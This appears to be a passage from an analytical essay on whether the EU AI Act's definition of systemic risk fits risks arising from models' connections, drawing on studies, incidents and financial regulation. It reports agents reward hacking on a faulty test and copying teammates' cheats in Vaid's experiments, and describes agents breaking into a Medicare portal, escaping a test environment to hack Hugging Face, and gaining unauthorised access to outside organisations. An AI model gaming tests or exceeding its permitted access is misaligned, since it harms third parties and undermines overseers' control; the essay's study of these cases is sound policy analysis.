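The Act mostly lacks this structural explanation of uncertainty. Its recital on chain reactions and the Code's references to cascades point towards structure, but the Act's definition ties the risk to the capabilities of the newest models, and the October note attributed the uncertainty to capabilities that nobody yet understood. That uncertainty should shrink as people study the models, but uncertainty that comes from structure can remain even after they understand every part of the system.

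On Carey's reading, the legal term is closer to what the IRGC calls an *emerging* risk, one that is still unfamiliar. The IRGC recommends detecting such risks early and revising decisions about them, and the Act provides for both through model evaluations, incident reports and the Commission's power to change the threshold. An emerging risk can later prove systemic, so both labels can apply to the same model at different times.

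Renn's answer to uncertainty is resilience. If a hospital can return to telephone bookings within an hour, it hardly needs to know whether its appointment system will fail once a year or once in fifty years. Some of the Act's extra duties help with recovery, since providers must correct serious problems and protect their models against attack. But these duties make the provider better prepared, and do not require the hospital to keep its telephone lines.

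He proposes addressing ambiguity through discussion with the people affected. The Act comes closer to his approach on this point. Carey counts more than a thousand participants in the drafting of the Code, including civil-society groups and the companies whose duties it would set out. Such discussion can help settle which harms matter most, provided the people running it explain their choices.

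## Does the risk lie in a model or in its connections?

The AI Act's definition ties systemic risk to the capabilities of advanced models, while Hacker and colleagues place it in the connections between a model and its surroundings. Testers could check what each position implies. If the risk lies in the model, tests of that model should reveal most of it. If it lies in the connections, the same model should be safe in one setting and harmful in another, and its score when tested alone should be a poor predictor of which settings are dangerous.

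People who argue about this often run together three things:

- *Large harm* concerns only size. An explosion that destroys a city's main hospital is a large harm even if nothing else fails.
- *Joint failure* means that many parts fail at the same time, for example because a hundred clinics use the same faulty software.
- A *cascade* requires one failure to cause the next. One clinic closes, its patients crowd into a second, and the second has to close too.

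Large harm on its own supports neither side, whereas joint failures and cascades both support the connections view.

### Agents that copied each other's cheating

AI agents are systems that work through a task by themselves, using tools such as a file editor. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. He ran 17 experiments and set out the design and analysis of each in writing beforehand. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked, and most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

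Each agent received a programming task with a set of automated tests. One test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to report the problem if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for instance by making its program return the answer the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a file of everyone's earlier work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team's instructions, telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. The first-round cheating therefore needed no connection between agents.

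Connections between agents mattered once there was a cheat to copy. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", also cheated.

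Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks working on this problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

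This is a cascade in the strict sense, but the 44% and 2% do not cleanly measure the effect of a neighbour, because Vaid placed the first cheater but did not choose which agents later ended up next to one. Agents also cheated more often, 14% against 0%, after seeing six honest teammates fail the wrong test, even though they had no cheat to copy. The experiments in which Vaid decided exactly what each agent saw are better evidence of cause. On a second problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated, so a planted cheat does not always spread.

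The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the wrong test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A comparison of two OpenAI models poses more of a problem for testing models in isolation.

| Accepted cheats in the file | Share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated | Share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 17% |
| One | 86% | 58% |
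| Three | 94% | 68% |

Each figure comes from 78 agents. Chance could easily explain the difference in the first row, but not the one in the second. Tests run only where no cheat was visible would have given no reason to think GPT-4.1 was the riskier model.

There is still a good case for testing individual models. In several of these experiments, the "teammate" was only a file that Vaid had prepared, so the agent never interacted with another agent. A developer could run the same check on a single model before release, and Vaid recommends that tests of advanced models include other agents' graded work.

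The reply limits what these results can show about connections. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from its individual components. Its examples are scenarios, such as AI traders in an electricity market all following the same trend. The spread of cheating is more predictable. Someone who knew how often one agent copies a cheat, and which agents could see each other's work, could predict roughly how far it would spread. Testing a single model can show how often it copies a cheat, but not which agents can see each other's work.

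### The same agents in different arrangements

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides a clearer case for locating the risk in connections, because only the grouping of the prompts changed. Agents in groups of nine decided whether to send requests to a resource called A, and each agent's prompt contained a number. The researchers divided the same 216 prompts among 24 groups in two ways. In one version, all nine members of a group had the same number, and in the other they had different numbers.

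With a model called Sol, agents requested A about equally often whether group members shared a number (160 times) or had different numbers (158 times). But groups with a shared number completed an average of only 5.12 of their eight jobs, and none completed all eight. Groups with different numbers averaged 7.25, and nine completed all eight. Agents with the same number presumably tended to make the same choice, so some groups sent too many requests to A and others too few.

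The arithmetic resembles that of the ten services and one supplier. The agents' average behaviour hardly changed, but they made the same choice together more often. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed the difference between the two versions. The result also depended on the model. One model, Haiku, chose A in every version, so the arrangement made no difference to its choices.

People who use AI agents seldom divide prompts so neatly. They are more likely to have their own agent try to get something that other people's agents are also trying to get. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where the users' requests could not all succeed. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served every user. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could communicate. The table shows the results for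 one model, Claude Opus 5.

| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes before a deadline | Value of completed changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar, with each patient's details in one call | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 83% | 71% |
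| A clinic's calendar, with the details spread over several calls | The same | 85% | 70% |

In the budget task, many agents did nothing. With another model, Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. No single agent had the job of deciding which work mattered most, and adding a team leader with that job improved results at every team size.

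Of the four settings, the clinic is closest to the invented hospital example. Its calendar was full, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. When Opus 5's agents failed an urgent patient, they had often booked a later day instead of moving anyone. Missing information was usually not the reason. Even when a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the urgent facts by the end in 80% of these failures.

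The effect of communication varied by task. Opus 5's teams scored only 7% in the budget task when they had no channel for messages. In the clinic, teams without a channel scored 81%, against about 70% for teams with one, probably because the agents could still read shared patient notes and had fewer messages to deal with.

The most important result for this dispute is that new instructions improved performance while the model stayed the same and every patient still had a separate agent. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the clinic not to pass an urgent patient on to some alternative, to act on relevant information even if it came from another caller, and to finish the booking before the call ended. Success with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator without these instructions.

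This result contradicts both sides' simplest claims, because the failure was not a fixed property of either Opus 5 or the connections. The same model later did very well, and a few sentences removed most of the failure. Those sentences belong to the *system* that someone builds around a model, along with the model's tools and access to data. The trouble was mostly poor coordination rather than a joint failure or a cascade, and poor coordination can make a group do badly without any failure spreading.

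More advanced agents do not always remove the problem. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) had seven small language models compete repeatedly for a limited resource. More sophisticated groups did better or worse depending on the capacity available per agent. These models were tiny by current standards, so the finding cannot be used to predict how larger ones will behave, but it is a reason to test them in the same way.

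### Different models with the same mistakes

A country's hospitals could try to avoid all depending on one company by buying models from several. This would protect them if one company's servers failed, but it would help much less if the models gave the same wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found substantial agreement between models even on questions both got wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of such questions, although they had no publicly stated direct relationship. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors.

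Asking several models to vote may therefore achieve little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

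Agents that run on the same model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten such agents together had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A hospital that asked ten copies of a model for a second opinion would get little more than one opinion.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two reasons why models fail together. Suppose that two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

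p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term depends only on how often each model errs, while the second depends on how much their errors coincide. In tests of 15 models, one way of reading the models' internal activity gave an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The next table uses those correlations in the formula, with invented error rates.

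| Error rate of each model | Correlation | Chance that both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 6.4% |

Here, halving the error rate helps much more than choosing a model from another family, even if the more accurate models err together more often. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice. Mixing families reduced joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method, and raised it slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, with another. These results suggest that the risk lies more in the models than in their connections, because the quality of each model mattered more than which models were paired.

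Which models are paired still matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the replies of 38 models to open-ended prompts. It measured shared structure by how well two models' replies compressed together, beyond what their length and mix of characters would explain. Models whose replies had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten sets of test questions, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

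The effect grew when Tieman and Markou removed each model's own typical level, so it came from the relationship between two models rather than from either one alone. It was still modest. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, against 12.7 for equally capable groups.

Findings about whether models agree too much depend on how much agreement would be expected from independent models. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), these findings can change drastically with that baseline and with the models and questions that researchers choose. For instance, when a question has an especially plausible wrong answer, models that have little else in common will tend to give it.

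*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. Its description of the three as in effect a single forecaster goes too far, because some of the correlation probably comes from how Spiro measured error and not from a shared flaw. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, because the same outcome determines both.

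Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, human forecasts moved towards the models' answers. However, Spiro could not tell whether the models had influenced people or both were getting closer to the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size Spiro estimated, so it could easily have missed a real one. The study is decent evidence of joint failure, but it does not show a cascade.

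### A breach and two outages

The best argument for looking at models is that one capable system can do damage without any other system failing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

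The breach did not require a chain of failures, and testing this one agent against a mock portal might have revealed the danger. But the breach also depended on the agent's internet access and a weakness in the portal, neither of which is part of a model. The harm was also small. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Marles calls the impact "relatively minor" because the agent reached aggregate statistics, not any individual's medical data.

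The incident therefore shows that one system can act harmfully by itself, but not that it can cause harm on the scale of a society. Help with chemical weapons remains the stronger example of how one system could cause harm on that scale, since such help would be dangerous even if the model had only one user.

A model's capability and its connections can also both contribute to the risk. Tieman and Markou mention the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved. The agents rarely refused. A weaker model might not have managed the attack, and a single agent would have been easier to stop.

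An outage would be the clearest example of shared dependence. In 2026, file uploads to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, failed for about four hours (OECD, *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage*, 2026). This was a joint failure, since people who needed uploads lost them at the same time, but the record contains no mention of harm beyond inconvenience or of effects on other sectors.

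Ordinary software has done much worse. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and banks and broadcasters struggled to operate. Most of this was joint failure, because the same update crashed the computers directly, although delays then spread from one flight to the next. The software did not need advanced capabilities to cause this damage. If an AI model became as widespread in the same kinds of organisation, an equally ordinary fault could do similar damage, but the CrowdStrike case does not show how likely that is.

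### The Act's line between models and systems

Carey argues that the AI Act creates a blind spot by separating models from systems. A model turns inputs into outputs, but people can't use it until someone builds it into a system with other components, such as an interface. In his account, the model's potential for systemic risk becomes real through the system.

If a company builds a general-purpose system on a model with systemic risk, and the system has no high-risk use, the company has much lighter duties than the model's provider. It mainly has to disclose when material is AI-generated. A product that seems harmless could then spread a serious problem without anyone having to assess the product for systemic risk.

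The experiments give Carey considerable support. The sentence that started the cheating in Vaid's teams, the instructions that rescued the clinic and the internet access of OpenAI's agent were all parts of the system around a model. The Code of Practice does not completely separate models from systems, since it asks providers to consider a model's access to tools and its interactions with other models. But a provider can examine only the settings it thinks of, and it may not know what its customers have built.

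Carey goes too far in suggesting that any system containing a model with systemic risk necessarily takes on that risk. If this were always true, examining the model would be enough, and the blind spot would matter much less. The clinic experiment suggests otherwise, because better instructions removed most of the same model's failures. A safer claim is that a system may inherit a model's dangers, reduce them or add new ones.

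### Evidence that could settle the question

The table sorts the main evidence by what it shows.

| Evidence | Large harm | Joint failure | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in Vaid's networks | No | Yes | Yes, in an experiment |
| Teams in Paliskara and colleagues | No | No, mostly poor coordination | No |
| Models that share wrong answers | No | Yes, on test questions | Not tested |
| Forecasts in Spiro | No | Yes, though probably overstated | Looked for but not detected |
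| ChatGPT and Codex upload fault | No | Yes | None reported |
| CrowdStrike update | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Medicare breach | No | No | No |

The experiments show that a model's surroundings can change its behaviour a great deal, which is enough to reject the idea that isolated tests reveal most of the risk. But they are not evidence that AI systems are close to causing a society-wide cascade. The only large harm in the table did not come from AI, and the behaviour seen in the experiments, such as copying a trick in a programming exercise, is far less serious than hospital closures.

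A better experiment would take perhaps ten models, test each alone, and then put all ten into the same twenty settings. If the models that did worst alone also did worst in nearly every setting, regulators could reasonably concentrate on models. If the ranking kept changing, tests of isolated models would be a poor basis for deciding which ones to regulate. The comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra is a small hint that the ranking does change. Vaid mentions another hint, a study by Hu and others in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, whereas a newer Claude model was the most honest in Vaid's own experiments. The models and tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

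Laboratory settings will always leave out some of what happens in hospitals and banks. Incident reports could fill part of the gap if they recorded the model's exact version, the tools and instructions it had, which other systems it could affect, and who depended on it. Similar harm wherever people used the same version would suggest that the risk lies mainly in the model, while serious harm only where many services relied on it, or where agents built on each other's work, would suggest that the risk lies mainly in the connections. Investigators would also need records from places where the same version caused no trouble, but companies have little reason to report those cases.

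## Can duties on single providers deal with harm that crosses sectors?

The AI Act's extra duties fall on the company that develops a model, but that company controls few of the connections through which harm can spread. For example, it does not choose a hospital's backup system, and it may not know that the hospital uses its model. A defender of the Act can reply that a law has to start somewhere, preferably with a company that an authority can inspect and fine. Whether that is enough depends on what the duties cover, how the AI Office enforces them and how much other laws contribute.

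### The Act's duties beside the IRGC's seven steps

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The IRGC wrote its seven steps for any organisation that is part of a larger system. The table pairs each step with the nearest duty under the Act or the Code of Practice.

| IRGC step | Nearest duty on the provider | What the duty leaves out |
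|---|---|---|
| Explore the system | Evaluate the model and analyse sources of risk | A map of the services that depend on the model |
| Develop scenarios | Write scenarios and model the pathways to harm | Most failures that involve several providers |
| Set goals and tolerable risk | Define acceptable levels of risk | A decision shared with those who would suffer the harm |
| Develop strategies with others | None | Joint plans with customers, rivals and authorities |
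| Deal with sudden shifts | Report serious incidents and correct the model | Backup arrangements for users |
| Choose, test and apply a strategy | Put safeguards in place and assign responsibility | Roles for anyone outside the company |
| Monitor and revise | Watch the model and update the assessment | Changes in how much society depends on it |

Scenarios are the closest match. The most important gap is the lack of a map of dependencies. A provider can count its direct customers but often doesn't know who uses its model through them. A hospital may buy appointment software from a small firm that reaches the model through a cloud company, so the provider's records show only the cloud company. Even complete records would cover just one provider. If half the hospitals use one model, half use another, and both models run in the same data centre, neither provider's records would show that a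 failure there could affect all the hospitals.

The Code's opening principles encourage cooperation, but no duty requires two providers to agree, for example, to keep some capacity free for each other's hospital customers. No one has to prepare those customers for a failure, either. The IRGC treats preparing for disruptions, accidents and crises as one of three broad strategies, and warns that close connections make a system less resilient if it has no buffer capacity. In a hospital, the buffer might be a printed list of tomorrow's patients and enough staff to answer the phones, neither of which a model's provider can supply.

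The comparison slightly favors the IRGC because its steps are voluntary, while a law needs duties that a company can perform. Some of the gaps in the table may therefore be for someone other than the company to fill.

Providers must report serious incidents, but the Act's definition of these incidents only partly covers cascading harm. Under Article 3(49), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, such as a death. Because indirect harm counts, investigators can follow a failure from one sector into the next. But a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible". If a faulty AI system stopped a city's water pumps for a day and engineers then restarted them, the disruption might not qualify under this heading, although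 the OECD would consider it a clear example of systemic failure.

Small, related failures can also go unreported. Suppose one fault makes 200 clinics each lose a morning's appointments. An authority would want to know about the combined failure, even though no single clinic has had a serious incident. Gomez and others compared the EU's reporting rules with California's and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents and no duty to report near misses. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) summarise that comparison in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* and find the same gaps in many other countries.

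### Computing power and tipping points

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold resembles a tipping point only superficially. Crossing it by a small amount changes a provider's legal position, but the amount of computing is fixed once training ends, while the location of a tipping point depends on the state of the surrounding system.

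Suppose the hospitals in a region normally run at 80% of capacity, and those that use a certain model have to send their patients elsewhere when it fails. If *L* is the normal load and *x* is the share of hospitals that use the model, the others then have to run at

L / (1 − x)

of their capacity. They cope as long as this is no more than 1, so the tipping point is at x = 1 − L.

| Normal load (L) | Share of hospitals using the model (x) | Load on the others when it fails |
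|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 94% |
| 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 80% | 25% | 107% |
| 90% | 15% | 106% |

In an ordinary month, the region can survive the failure of a model that 15% of its hospitals use, but it cannot in a bad winter, when hospitals are at 90% load. The model and the computing power used to train it are the same in both seasons. The example assumes that patients cannot wait and that the remaining hospitals share them evenly. More realistic assumptions would change the tipping point, but it still would not depend on how the model was trained.

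There is a better argument for linking computing power to tipping points. Kolt and colleagues compare the sudden appearance of new abilities in larger models to water freezing at a certain temperature. GPT-3, for instance, could learn a new task from a few examples, although its design was much like that of earlier, smaller models. A threshold for training computation could then be a rough guess at where dangerous abilities appear. But they also say that nobody can predict exactly which abilities will appear, and that a finished model can gain new ones when it is given more computing power during use. A count of training operations would miss abilities gained during use.

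According to figures Kolt and colleagues cite, the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024. At fourfold growth, a frontier model that had just reached the threshold would have used one-sixteenth as much computing power as the frontier models of two years later. The Commission can raise the threshold to keep up, but the threshold would then track AI companies' progress rather than the growth of society's dependence on their products.

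None of this matters much if the threshold only selects whom to examine. The European Central Bank directly supervises eurozone banks with more than €30 billion in assets, although crossing that line does not in itself make a bank dangerous. The threshold gives supervisors a simple rule for deciding where to spend their time, and they can also take on a smaller bank if it is important to a country's economy. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on its impact, including its number of business users.

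This justifies the threshold well as a way of choosing companies, but it doesn't justify the definition of systemic risk, which Hacker and colleagues want to keep separate. A bank's size is also a fair guide to the damage its collapse would do. Training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do and probably some guide to how many people use it, but a poor guide to how easily they could manage without it.

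### What the companies' own safety rules cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code of Practice and publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The 2025 versions concentrated on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's thresholds concerned weapons and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's framework also covered harmful manipulation and models that resist human control.

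None of the three limited how many essential services may depend on one model, or called for assessing what would stop working if the model did. The companies test whether their models can carry out a cyberattack, which could start a cascade of failures, but they did not plan to trace how the damage would spread from sector to sector.

OpenAI's 2025 framework helps explain the omission. To track a risk in its own category, OpenAI required, among other things, that the harm be "net new", meaning roughly that people could not have caused it on the same scale with the tools of 2021, and that it be immediate or impossible to remedy. A nationwide failure of hospital appointments would probably not count as net new, because ordinary software could cause the same failure. Slowly growing dependence would be hard to call immediate. These conditions are reasonable for deciding which laboratory tests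 to run, but they exclude much of what the OECD and Renn call systemic.

The published frameworks are incomplete evidence of what the companies do. The Code lets a provider give the AI Office more detail than it gives the public, and a company's engineers may plan carefully for outages without calling this safety work. Contracts with business customers often promise that a service will be available for a certain share of the time. If it isn't, the customer usually gets a credit on its bill, but the credit does not restore the services that the outage interrupted, such as care at a clinic.

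### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, acting for the Commission, has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order a provider to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €200 billion could be fined up to €6 billion.

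The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on someone else's model. The channel for downstream firms could help the office find shared dependence, since those firms know things about their suppliers' failures that the suppliers may not.

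The first test of the law concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the office found insufficient. The office's requests to leading providers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

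In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists its questions, which covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal investigations could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

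Most of these questions are about how one company contains its own models. The question about effects in the EU is a partial exception, because an answer could show how far the damage spread. This focus suits the two incidents, in which a laboratory's agents did the harm and better containment would have prevented it. The questions are not good evidence that the AI Office has no interest in dependence, because it has not yet faced a comparable case of dependence.

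The incidents have also exposed a gap unrelated to cascades. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, not for an accidental escape, even one in which an agent breaks into another company's computers. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption means the Act does not apply to the testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a provider's duties can fail to cover harm to other companies even when the provider is the obvious one to hold responsible.

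Enforcement also depends on providers telling the truth. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. If an authority cannot check how a company trained its model, it would have even more difficulty checking what the company says about who relies on the model.

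### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. Those rules bind the firms that build and use AI systems, so until they apply, more depends on the duties of model providers.

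The Omnibus also changed the division of supervision between the EU and national authorities. The AI Office already had sole responsibility for general-purpose models. It now also supervises AI systems built on such a model if the same corporate group made both, and systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include financial institutions and the courts, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

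For platforms, this is an improvement. According to the recitals, the authorities should coordinate their work and start from the risk assessments that platforms already carry out under the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues had worried that separate authorities would each examine half of a combined product.

This changes little in the hospital example. If a Danish firm builds appointment software on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a Danish authority supervises the software. A French authority supervises a French product built on the same model. Each supervisor could do its work well without noticing that a single fault in the model would stop both products.

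Timing may also be a problem. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system under its supervision, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Four months is ordinary for an investigation, and the office can move faster, but Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for intervening against cascading risks is strongest at the start, when the authorities know least. They compare early intervention to closing borders in a pandemic, which achieves little once the disease is everywhere. Recital 29 asks the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent expert staff, without which early action is unlikely.

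### How financial supervisors divide the work

Before 2008, bank supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound, which economists call *microprudential* supervision. *Macroprudential* supervision is checking whether the whole financial system is sound. A small calculation shows why the two checks can give different results.

Suppose ten banks each own €20 billion of the same bond, and each can absorb a loss of €3 billion. In an emergency, each plans to raise cash by selling half its bonds. If one bank does this, the price falls by 2% and that bank loses about €0.4 billion. If all ten do it and the effect on the price is proportional, the price falls by 20% and each bank loses about €4 billion, which is more than it can absorb. A supervisor who examined the banks separately would approve all ten plans, even though they would fail if carried out together. The British Academy's letter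 to the Queen made the same point about the 2008 financial crisis.

AI users could make the same mistake. Twenty hospitals might each name the same call centre as their backup if their appointment software fails. Each plan would pass an inspection, but if the software failed at all twenty hospitals at once, the call centre would be overwhelmed within the hour.

After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors kept the existing duties on individual banks and added others that depend on a bank's place in the financial system or on the state of the economy. For instance, EU countries can make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast and relax the requirement in a downturn. Unlike the AI Act's threshold, this requirement changes as the danger builds up. An equivalent for AI might require more backup capacity as more hospitals adopted the same model.

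The finance comparison therefore supports part of each side's case. Duties on single firms can be half of a good system, but financial regulation has another half, with its own data and authority.

### Whether other EU laws supply the missing half

Kolt and colleagues describe a possible loop between sectors, in which an AI system controls the water supply that cools a data centre, and the data centre runs AI systems, perhaps including the one that controls the water. A fault anywhere in the loop could come back to where it started. No duty on a model's provider covers the whole loop, but several other EU laws cover parts of it.

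| Law or body | What it covers | Can a model provider fall under it? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (2022) | How essential sectors depend on one another, and how important operators prepare for disruption | Hardly, since AI models are not a listed category |
| NIS2 Directive (2022) | Cybersecurity, backups and the security of suppliers | Possibly, if its service counts as cloud computing |
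| Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (2022) | Technology used by financial firms, including critical suppliers | Yes, if enough of finance relies on it |
| European Systemic Risk Board | Threats to the financial system as a whole | No, it can only warn and recommend |

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive comes closest to the risk-governance concept. It covers eleven sectors, including energy, health and drinking water. Each member state must assess how far these sectors depend on one another and how a serious disruption in one would affect the rest. It must then identify the operators whose failure would be most disruptive, considering how many people rely on them and whether there are alternatives. Those operators, which can include hospitals, must prepare for disruptions and plan how to recover. These legally binding duties resemble the IRGC's first step and its advice on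 resilience.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive is of limited use against AI harm that crosses sectors, because it leaves cybersecurity to NIS2 and exempts digital infrastructure from most of the duties on operators. It was written mainly for events such as floods and sabotage. It would still allow a member state to estimate how many of its hospitals would stop operating if a particular AI service did, and to include the answer in its risk assessment.

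On the digital side, NIS2 requires hospitals, water companies and many others to manage the security of their networks, keep backups, consider the weaknesses of their direct suppliers and give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A model provider that sells access over the internet may itself count as a cloud company, though the definition predates current AI services and could be disputed. The law is well suited to outages but poorly suited to a case where two models give the same wrong medical advice, because both services are working normally in terms of network security.

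Like a provider's customer list, the duty concerning direct suppliers covers only one step of the supply chain, in this case upstream. The hospital examines the software firm but may never learn which model the software uses. NIS2 allows national authorities, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency to assess critical supply chains together. They could assess AI models this way, which would probably be the quickest way to map these dependencies without a new law.

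DORA, which has applied since January 2025, already produces such a map for finance. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, consider whether they rely too heavily on one of them, and plan how to leave. The EU's financial authorities use the registers to find suppliers whose failure would endanger the sector, and can then inspect those suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19, using criteria that do not include how capable a supplier's AI models are. The list included Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which all belong to groups that also develop AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

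The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the whole financial system but cannot give orders. It can address a recommendation to an authority, which must follow it or explain why not. In December 2025, its scientific committee published a report on AI and systemic risk that raised several concerns, including the small number of AI suppliers, firms' use of similar models and users' excessive trust in AI.

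Together, these laws are the strongest argument for leaving the AI Act as it is. A defender can say that the Act deals with the model, NIS2 with the network and the Resilience Directive with the hospital, and that no single law should try to do all three. This is nearly convincing in finance, where one set of authorities has the register, the power to inspect and an adviser who looks at the financial system as a whole. In health care the pieces exist, but nobody is required to put them together. The AI Office knows the models and a national health authority knows the hospitals, but which hospitals use which models may be recorded only in the files of a software firm that neither has any reason to inspect.

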